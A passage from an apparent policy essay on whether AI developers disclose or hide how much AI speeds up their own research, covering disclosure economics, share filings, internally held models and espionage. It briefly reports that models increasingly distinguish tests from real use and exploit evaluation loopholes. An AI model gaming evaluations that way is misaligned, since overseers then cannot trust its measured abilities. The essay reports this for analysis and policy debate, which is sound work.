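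Silence can also provoke rivals. If firms hide good news from their competitors, a competitor will read silence as good news and expand. A firm with only moderately good news may then prefer to publish it to hold the competitor back. Verrecchia points out that this pressure from rivals can bring unravelling back. An AI developer with a small speedup might likewise want competitors to know how small it is, so that they don't panic. If developers keep their speedups secret and each assumes that the others are far ahead, they might race harder than they would in an open industry.

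In these models, the effect of competition on disclosure depends on whether the competitor is already in the market. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models a competitor that has not yet entered. Greater competition then leads to more disclosure, because firms that might attract entrants have a reason to publish discouraging news. In other models, where both firms already produce, greater competition leads to less disclosure. AI has both kinds of competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete directly, and well-funded newcomers are deciding whether to join them.

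How rivals respond also depends on how they compete. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, compared firms that compete on output with firms that compete on price. The table shows the disclosure policy that firms do best to commit to before they learn their news, and the usual intuition for it.

| What the firm knows | Rivals choose quantities | Rivals choose prices |
|---|---|---|
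| Demand for the product | Silence, because good news leads rivals to produce more | Disclosure, because good news leads rivals to raise prices |
| Its own costs | Disclosure, because low costs lead rivals to produce less | Silence, because low costs lead rivals to cut prices |

A research speedup is most like news about costs, because it lets a developer make the same progress with less work. In the bottom row, the developer gains from announcing its lead if rivals respond by pulling back, but does better to keep quiet if they respond by matching it. The models can't predict which response is more likely in AI, where companies compete on quality as well as price.

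Verrecchia acknowledged that the field had no central paradigm and that results were highly sensitive to each model's assumptions. For example, some models predict that firms disclose more when managers know much more than investors, and others predict that they disclose less. The theory is therefore a better guide to which facts matter than to what a particular company will do.

### Evidence from firms that redact

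Three studies of American companies offer evidence on whether proprietary costs influence real decisions. Public companies must file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, but they can redact commercially sensitive passages from the public version. The redactions are visible, so researchers can tell when a company has withheld information.

In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) examined firms that asked to withhold parts of their contracts. Firms in more competitive industries were more likely to ask, as the theory of proprietary cost predicts. Redaction was also associated with less liquid shares, which are harder to trade without moving the price. This suggests investors were warier of trading when they knew information was missing.

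*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) examines companies selling shares to the public for the first time, when the pressure to inform investors should be greatest. Almost 40% of them redacted information, and those that did sold their shares at a larger discount to the price at the end of the first day's trading. Many firms kept secrets even though it seems to have cost them money. Some of the extra discount may instead arise because firms with valuable secrets tend to be harder to value.

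Glaeser (2018), in *The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency*, has a stronger design. American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, so Glaeser could compare firms whose state had just strengthened protection with firms elsewhere. Firms that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information but volunteered more information of other kinds. Overall, they became less transparent.

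Glaeser's result is the most useful for understanding AI developers, because it shows that a firm can publish more and still become less transparent. AI developers can publish more figures on how much code AI writes, at relatively little commercial risk, while becoming more secretive about their methods. The comparison is limited because the three studies concern contracts, share sales and ordinary trade secrets. In the first two, firms had to file documents with a regulator, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily.

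### Where the theory fits AI developers badly

The simplest models of disclosure assume that managers care about today's share price. Verrecchia called this the thorniest problem with the early work, since shareholders might prefer that managers never spent money on disclosure just to raise the price briefly. He allowed that the current price matters to a firm that is about to issue shares. The assumption therefore fits AI developers quite well, since Anthropic is preparing a share sale and developers in general need outside capital to pay for computers.

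Verification is a much bigger problem. Dye's 1986 paper depends on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. Dye defends this by noting that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. Auditors can check a budget, but there is no accepted method for checking a research speedup, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the assumptions used.

Unravelling can't begin if investors can't check claims. Suppose any developer in the first illustration can claim any figure. If investors believed the claims, every developer would claim 1. So investors ignore the claims and value every developer at 0.5, even those that publish nothing, and silence carries no penalty. A developer at 0.9 would like to prove its speed but can't, and outsiders may mistake its silence for secrecy.

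Real claims fall somewhere between verified and empty. Verrecchia cites work on unverifiable claims, which economists call cheap talk, showing that a firm's statement may be more believable when two audiences react to it differently. For example, a developer that exaggerates its speedup to impress investors also risks alarming regulators. He also cites work showing that a firm that reports repeatedly may tell the truth to protect its reputation. A regular index gives outsiders something to compare with the models the company later releases. Legal liability also makes claims more credible, so Anthropic's warning in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold deserves more weight than the same sentence in a blog post. Verrecchia notes, however, that the honesty of statements about the future is harder to assess.

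The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, applies this concern to AI. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended an approach of "trust but verify", with independent checks on developers' safety claims. Testing the models may not be enough for such checks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a benchmark score overstates a model's ability, it could also make the speedup that produced the model look larger than it was.

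The models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. When Milgrom's buyer is told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. An investor reasoning this way would take Anthropic's "at least 1.5x" to mean about 1.5x. A regulator worried about fast progress would instead take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under 2. The private version of the Risk Report shows that the regulator would have been close. When audiences fear opposite things, a vague statement has no single most sceptical reading, so there is less pressure to replace it with an exact figure.

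A developer also does not know exactly how much AI is speeding up its own research, whereas Verrecchia's basic model assumes that the manager knows the firm's private news perfectly. If a company's staff disagree about the speedup, it could sincerely choose a low estimate from a wide range. Investors who later learned that the speedup was higher could not easily tell whether the company had been cautious or had hidden the truth.

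Finally, the illustrations assume many developers, but only a handful compete at the frontier. Investors, journalists and former employees study each one closely, so one company's silence is easier to notice and hiding should be harder. With so few companies, though, each announcement also matters more to rivals, so the proprietary cost of disclosure is probably larger too. An evaluator that certified the size of a speedup, but not the methods behind it, could solve the verification problem. Rivals and regulators would still react to a large speedup, so the fastest developer would still have that reason to refuse.

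## Why companies also advertise their speed

Anthropic redacted most of METR's evidence in November 2026, after months of publishing figures on how much of its own work Claude does. OpenAI had announced that it had an automated research intern. Both companies have reasons to keep quiet, but they also want capital, good researchers and a say in how governments regulate AI. A reputation for speed helps them get all three, especially if they can choose which facts to publish.

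### Investors and the share offerings of 2026

AI developers need enormous amounts of outside money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. He interprets the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic is therefore asking investors for money largely on the prospect of faster research.

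Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists SpaceX's large stock offering in June 2026, followed by Anthropic's, with OpenAI's expected in 2027. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June in a short notice under Rule 135, which lets a company say that it plans an offering. The notice gave no price or number of shares. SmarterX, an AI education company, pointed out that Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which includes figures on code and experiments, came out at about the same time. The announcement and the essay both followed a funding round that valued Anthropic at roughly $965 billion. Investors could read the essay while they decided what the company was worth, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote it for them.

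US securities law discourages publicity that stirs up demand for shares before registration, which is why such notices are so bare. An essay about research is not on its face an offer of shares, even if it makes them more attractive. The rules for the registration statement are stricter. No rule specifically requires a company to disclose a research speedup, but the company must describe the risks to the investment, and buyers can sue over a materially false statement or a misleading omission. The legal protection that companies usually get for forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering. A cautious lawyer would therefore avoid promising fast progress and would include many warnings about it.

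Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages Anthropic filed on 26 October, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives a word count of 69,800, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Length is weak evidence of candour, though, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

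In the first version of the filing, Anthropic warned generally that its "increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development" might make its models improve faster than its safeguards, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The amended version of 2 November was more specific. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, on the Romanian site Ziare.com, reports that Anthropic admitted it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might fail again. In the same version, Anthropic cited internal assessments of future models when it warned that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company had not found that any current model exceeded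 the threshold. Neither account gives a multiple for how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research.

Three days later, METR published its estimate of about twice the old pace. Anthropic had reviewed METR's report for redactions, so it probably knew the conclusion when it amended the filing. Saying nothing would then have been legally dangerous. If that is what happened, the risk of liability to investors led Anthropic to make a statement that its August Risk Report had not contained.

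The same statement can also attract investors who want growth. A warning that progress may soon accelerate dramatically gives them a reason to buy, without the company promising anything. The business magazine Inc. Russia suggested that frightening statements in financial documents may partly serve as marketing, while accepting that Claude's abilities really had improved sharply that year. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to humanity and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company.

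It is hard to say how much investors value research speed. Some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to a Reuters report cited in the same article on the filing. They were reacting to ordinary financial news, and there is no similar evidence for an announcement about research speed, so the case for an investor motive rests more on reasoning than on observed prices.

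An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that a publicly listed developer has a strong incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it, because it gives shareholders quarterly guidance and has computing contracts it can't cancel. The article also explains that the SEC can delay an offering but can't block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The SEC therefore receives filings that warn investors about fast research but has no power over the research itself.

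### Recruits

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that many candidates have joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Mowshowitz quotes the passage.

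Mowshowitz likes the effect but doubts that candidates' stated reasons are reliable. A candidate who wants to look like a good cultural fit may name a practice that didn't really determine their decision, and the rival then overestimates how much recruits care about it.

Amodei was writing about responsible practices, but competition for recruits should push companies to advertise their speed too. If researchers turned down a job because another company's internal models let them run more experiments, the company that lost them would want to advertise its own tools. The same competition could make companies more open, if enough candidates asked for openness. Recruits are also harder to fool than investors, since many can ask a friend who already works at the company.

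Speed does not appeal to every recruit. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One of them, a professor, expected that companies with self-improving AI would need fewer researchers. Others said that "deep believers" in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the leading developers. A company that advertises its speed may therefore attract the people most inclined to believe its claims, which would make its staff's estimates of the speedup less reliable.

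### Influence over regulation

A developer that says its research is accelerating gives lawmakers a reason to act soon and to ask its advice on how to do so. In his essay, Amodei warns about the pace of AI development and proposes legislation, including independent testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Critics suspect that companies ask for rules that suit them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports on the dispute over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies that keep their weights private would benefit if governments scrutinised open models more closely. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say this could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw an open model or repair its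 safeguards once the weights are out. He may be right, even though his company would gain if others accepted his argument.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that works on AI law, praised Amodei's essay but said Anthropic's record did not match it, Common Dreams reported on 1 December. He said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models except when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposed writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

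The incentive reverses when a law or policy attaches duties to speed. A company then wants lawmakers to believe that AI research is moving fast in general, but that its own models are still below the threshold where the duties apply. It may also treat a legal filing as a formality. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as having one submission for the law, the framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 on the most capable AI models, and another "for real", its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator could read the required document and miss the company's actual commitments, although keeping two documents is not evidence of deception.

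### Claims that outsiders can't check

Outsiders can check some of the achievements that companies advertise. In April 2026, OpenAI showed that an internal model had solved three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Mowshowitz, *AI #162*). Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. A company can't prove a research speedup this way, because measuring it requires an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI, which no one has observed. Even METR, with months of access, had to guess how much AI had contributed.

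A company risks little by exaggerating its speed if outsiders can't detect it. The more sceptical researchers in the interviews by Field and colleagues said that leading developers depend on investors and so have an incentive to over-promise. Resident evaluators could make exaggeration riskier. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to giving such evaluators "employee-like access", but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given them less, partly to protect their intellectual property.

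A company can also give different impressions to different audiences without saying anything false. Suppose a developer believes its speedup is between 1.3x and 3x. It can tell investors that the gain may be as high as 3x, and tell a regulator whose rules apply from 2x that it has not established that it has reached 2x. Neither audience could show that the company had misled it.

A company can influence how fast its progress appears by choosing which measure to publicize. Anthropic's published figures range from an eightfold rise in code per engineer to 1.7x for model progress, and a reader would get a very different impression from the first alone than from the second alone. The company can also reassure people with statements about current models while exciting them with statements about the next ones.

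Anthropic's wording changed as this reasoning predicts, from "not yet" in the August Risk Report to the warning in the November share filing. But this is weak evidence of motive, because the company's research may have accelerated in the eleven weeks between the two statements, and investors and regulators could read both. METR's comparison of the public and private Risk Reports is better evidence of understatement.

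### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer can also hide a speedup by keeping its best models for its own staff. Outsiders judge progress mostly by the models they can use, so they will underestimate how fast AI is improving if those models fall further and further behind the internal ones.

Field and colleagues asked the 25 researchers they interviewed whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would vary, for example by company. The table shows how many interviews included each reason.

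| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kept internal | Release would speed up competitors | 12 |
| Kept internal | Computers are scarce and worth more when used for research | 10 |
| Kept internal | Others could copy or misuse the capabilities | 6 |
| Released | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Released | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Released | Some companies' business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
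| Released | Outside customers can put the models to valuable uses that the developer doesn't know about | 4 |
| Released | The knowledge would get out anyway | 3 |

A developer can use the same computers to serve customers or to run its own research, which may give it a reason to keep a model private. One former employee of a leading developer guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But a startup founder said that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show growing revenue. Participants also mentioned employees who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Both make a speedup harder to hide, but neither gives the public access to the model. A leak is also more likely to reveal that a model exists than how much it speeds up research.

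These interviews are better evidence of which reasons people find persuasive than of what companies will do. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, some on the recommendation of others. One author developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions. The interviews predate most of the internal models of 2026.

Withholding a model can be good publicity. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model only to a selected group of companies, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. *Release tension* (2026) describes an Asian bank that was left out, whose directors soon pressed their chief executive to find a way to join. A company can therefore advertise how powerful a model is while keeping the model from most people, including those who want to test the claims.

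Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on 2 December, argues that the gap between internal and public models will widen by default. He expects the drawbacks of release to grow and the benefits to shrink for the leading developer. Staff who prepare a release have to build misuse filters and customer interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills such as slide design that matter little for AI research. This work takes effort away from the next model, which is a greater loss when research is moving faster. He also expects each release to become less popular as models begin to take over whole office jobs, so releasing a strong model could provoke a government reaction that using it privately would not. He adds that revenue from the current model looks small next to what a company expects to earn by reaching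 superintelligence first.

Patel starts with a developer that always releases its models two months after its own staff get them, which puts the public two months of progress behind. If research doubles in speed, the same delay puts the public behind by what used to be four months of progress.

A growing delay between internal use and public release can hide the speedup altogether. Suppose a developer is already working at 2x, and over a year its delay lengthens steadily from two months to eight. In January the public has what staff had the previous November. The following January it has what staff had in May. In twelve months the public has received six months of the developer's work, which at 2x equals a year's progress at the old pace. Anyone tracking released models would see no acceleration, even though the gap between internal and public models had grown from four months of old-pace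 progress to sixteen. METR could avoid this problem at Anthropic because it had scores for unreleased models and the dates on which staff first used them.

Patel's forecast depends on the leader being able to afford the delay. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing and attributed the slowdown partly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. A company in that position loses customers by holding back a better model. One PhD student in the interviews expected companies to use distillation, which trains a cheaper model to imitate the best one. Selling the cheaper model could reduce the loss of customers while the developer kept its lead in research.

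Safety is another reason for delay. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, so this slows the research itself, whereas withholding a finished model delays only public access. Patel accepts that developers should take time to make a model safe before release, but he thinks a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help build its successor. He would require 90 days of public use before a model could be used that way. Without such a rule, outsiders who see no new model can't tell whether the developer is repairing its safeguards or protecting its lead, and it may well be doing both.

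## The security case for silence: spies and theft

Developers also have a security reason to say little about their strongest models. A model that speeds up AI research would be valuable to a government that wanted to catch up, and some governments employ spies to steal such technology. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a rival state that stole a model's weights could erase years of technological advantage, and protecting weights against the most capable adversaries is among the hardest problems in AI security.

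### What a spy learns from a disclosure

An intelligence service has limited staff and has to choose its targets. Knowing that AI is speeding up a developer's research helps it choose. Many companies use AI to write code, but only a few train the most capable models, and fewer still have said that AI makes those models improve faster.

A thief who knows the size of the speedup can judge how much effort the theft is worth. Reproducing a 1.1x speedup would give the thief a little over a month of extra progress in a year, while reproducing a 2x speedup would give a full extra year. An intelligence service that spent in proportion to the expected gain would spend ten times as much to get the 2x speedup.

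Even a rough account of why a company's AI research has sped up helps a spy decide what to steal. A company that is faster only because it has bought more computers offers little to copy. METR's published guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that most of the gain comes from models and methods, which a thief could copy. Dated figures narrow the search further because they can point to a particular internal model.

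### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares the theft of weights with the theft of methods. A thief who copies a model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research. A secret method can't be run like a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Applying it takes computers, data and engineers, though a thief without them could sell the method to someone who has them.

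Secret training methods are also harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but a training method exists in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Some of the most important methods can be described in a few sentences.

A research speedup makes stolen secrets more valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who is a year behind and steals all the missing methods can get the same results with about a third of the computing power. If a speedup doubled the rate, the halving time would be four months, and the same theft would let the thief use an eighth of the computing power.

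The weights of a model that does research are a special case, because they share the main advantage of an algorithmic secret. A stolen ordinary product starts to go out of date immediately, but a stolen research model can help build its successor. Suppose a leading developer works at 2x, and a foreign competitor that is a year behind works at 1x. The table shows how far behind the competitor would be a year later, assuming that any model it steals first brings it level with the leader.

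| What the competitor steals | Its pace afterwards | Distance behind after a year, in progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1x | 2 years |
| An ordinary product | 1x | 1 year |
| A research model, with too few computers to use it fully | 1.5x | 6 months |
| A research model, with enough computers | 2x | None |

The last row shows the thief's best case. The thief would lack the leader's internal tools and the staff who know how to use them, and the leader's own speedup would probably keep rising. A country short of advanced chips is more likely to end up in the row above.

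### Fuchs, Hall and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case of how much time stolen research can save, because archives and decrypted messages have revealed much of what the spies did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on the main histories, focuses on two physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, offered information to Soviet intelligence while working in Britain and continued after he moved to the American project. Ted Hall, the project's youngest physicist, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19.

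Both men reported on ways to enrich uranium, and both passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The simplest kind of bomb needs highly enriched uranium, and the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from the poorer ore it had, but a plutonium bomb works only with a much more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze the core. The stolen design therefore weakened the Western attempt to control uranium. A stolen training method could similarly weaken limits on the sale of advanced chips by letting a country get more from the chips it has.

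The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway cites estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from its spies. By those estimates, spying saved two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spies saved much time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty". The essay treats Holloway's dates as an informed guess, but finds them plausible because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

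Even a small gain in time may have had large effects. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the Americans. By Holloway's dates, he would not have had any by then without espionage.

Soviet engineers also learned from the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project that the American government released days after the bombing of Hiroshima. They used it as a checklist of problems to solve. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had thought the secrets to protect were the advanced technical details. His critics thought even the general outline would save a rival time, and Gordin thinks they were closer to the truth. This counts against publishing even a rough account of what caused a speedup in AI research.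 It is weaker evidence against publishing the size of the speedup, because the Smyth Report explained methods and a bare multiple does not.

Stolen secrets may help a rival less in AI than they did with the atomic bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in the world and could use what they received, but an AI developer with too few computers might not be able to. Stolen ideas are also less useful if AI progress comes mostly from larger scale. In another respect, AI theft may be more dangerous. Atomic spies could not copy the American physicists' judgement about what to try next, whereas a thief who stole a research model's weights would get whatever judgement the model had learned. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models still choose worse next steps than a researcher who is on a good path, so this is more a danger of later models than of present ones.

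### The public record of AI theft

The best-known prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who founded an AI company in China while Google still employed him. In January 2026, a jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). It convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the case the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

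In August, less than seven months after the espionage convictions, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw them out because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

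The State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four other Chinese firms on 19 October. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). One of the firms, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied ever investing in Ding's company (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

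Ding copied files for about a year, so the case is good evidence that an insider can take a great deal from a leading developer. It does not suggest that publicity about research speed attracts thieves, because he started in May 2022, years before developers published figures on their speedups. The documents were also about the infrastructure for training models.

Most American accusations against Chinese developers concern the copying of American models by distillation, through services the American companies sell. The NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that these firms had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024, that the Chinese government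 probably knew, and that distillation significantly shortens development times. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese developers held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the American claims as an attack on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

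It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A joint report by House committees, published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), found that much of the country's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, but they count distillation from reasoning models as one of these innovations. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

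Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so a developer can protect its best model from distillation by keeping it internal. This is one of the better security arguments for holding a model back. It is a weaker argument for hiding the size of a speedup, unless the speedup comes from a model already on sale. In that case, publishing the figure helps imitators decide which model to copy.

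No one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is weak evidence that none has happened. American and British codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, four years after the first atomic test. They also identified Hall, but he denied everything, and the US government let him go because a trial would have revealed that it could read Soviet messages. The public learned about him in 1995. A government that discovered a theft of weights today might have similar reasons to keep quiet.

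### How well developers protect their models

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out the usual scale of five security levels. SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The 2026 RAND report adds a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets. Its first two levels are ordinary good practice and its third resembles what defence contractors already do, but the top two would change how a company works and might need government help.

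METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists protection of model weights among the components they share, but these promises vary in precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's aim to make its weights extremely hard for non-state actors, and "eventually" states, to steal, and gives it a score of 0% for measurable security thresholds.

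Outsiders can only estimate how well developers meet their promises. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4. The speaker added that no one had stated this publicly.

If the guess is roughly right, present defences are not built to stop a state that has singled out one company. An older edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety commitments, set a standard meant to stop most attackers but not "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". This is a good argument for not publishing the size of a speedup, because a company with such defences relies partly on not being any state's main target, and a published 2x could change that.

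Developers may also strengthen their security too late. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL4 security only once humans are basically no longer involved in the research. Anthropic appears to have reached a speedup of about 2x while people still directed the work, so a model could be worth stealing long before it triggered that protection.

### What silence does not protect

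Capable intelligence services probably already know which companies matter. Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy while the Manhattan Project was still secret, and the distillation that the American agencies describe began before developers published most of their figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are obvious targets whatever they announce, so admitting that AI is speeding up their research probably adds little to the danger. Publishing how large the speedup was for a particular model on a particular date could still change a service's priorities, but none of the known cases began that way.

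An intelligence service with a source inside a company may also know how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Silence would then keep the figure only from the public and perhaps from the company's own government. In a November 2026 episode of its podcast, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with risks from AI, said it was "entirely possible" that China was already stealing model weights from American companies and so had more access to their models than the US government did. The episode gave no evidence for this.

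Groves's security had a similar fault. He was particularly afraid that Congress would discover the Manhattan Project's enormous budget and cut it off. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that keeping politicians and the public ignorant was one of the main aims of the project's counterintelligence. It did keep them ignorant, but it failed to stop the Soviet spies, who made up less than 0.1% of the workforce. It failed partly because two agencies that were hostile to each other shared the job of catching spies, but the focus on Congress may also have drawn effort away from that job.

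Strong security also hinders research and safety work. At RAND's highest security level, no one could work on more than one of the most sensitive subjects, staff would face travel restrictions, and some might live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine knowledge from several areas. The experts they consulted mostly agreed on the drawbacks and on the need for security, but not on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular company. Safety evaluators need to combine knowledge too. To judge Anthropic's pace, METR needed data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models together. A company that strictly divided this knowledge would have to break its own rules to let an evaluator see it.

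Suspicion of staff can also backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Strict background checks at the most careful AI developers could similarly drive good researchers to less careful ones.

Secrecy about a speedup can also hide poor security. When a developer says that its research pace has doubled, officials can ask whether its defences are good enough for the model behind the speedup. A developer that says nothing avoids the question, so a badly protected company has a reason to stay silent other than preventing theft. Confidential reports would let officials ask the question without informing spies, provided the officials kept the reports secure.

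Outsiders can't easily tell when a company uses security as a pretext, because they rarely see what it has removed. In March 2026, METR checked the five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had said that four of them protected intellectual property. METR found the labels appropriate, although one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. These small inaccuracies don't suggest that Anthropic was inventing reasons.

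## Government secrecy, from atomic physics to AI

Anthropic decided for itself which passages METR could publish. The American government could take that decision away from AI developers, as it did with atomic physicists. Between 1939 and 1946, control over what physicists published passed from individual scientists to a voluntary committee and then to the army, and finally a law made some knowledge secret no matter who discovered it.

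### Szilard's plea and Joliot's refusal

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, the split releases more neutrons, and these split more atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of such a reaction in the 1930s, before anyone had found an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other, according to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based largely on the participants' papers. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work and considered secrecy alien to science.

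In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

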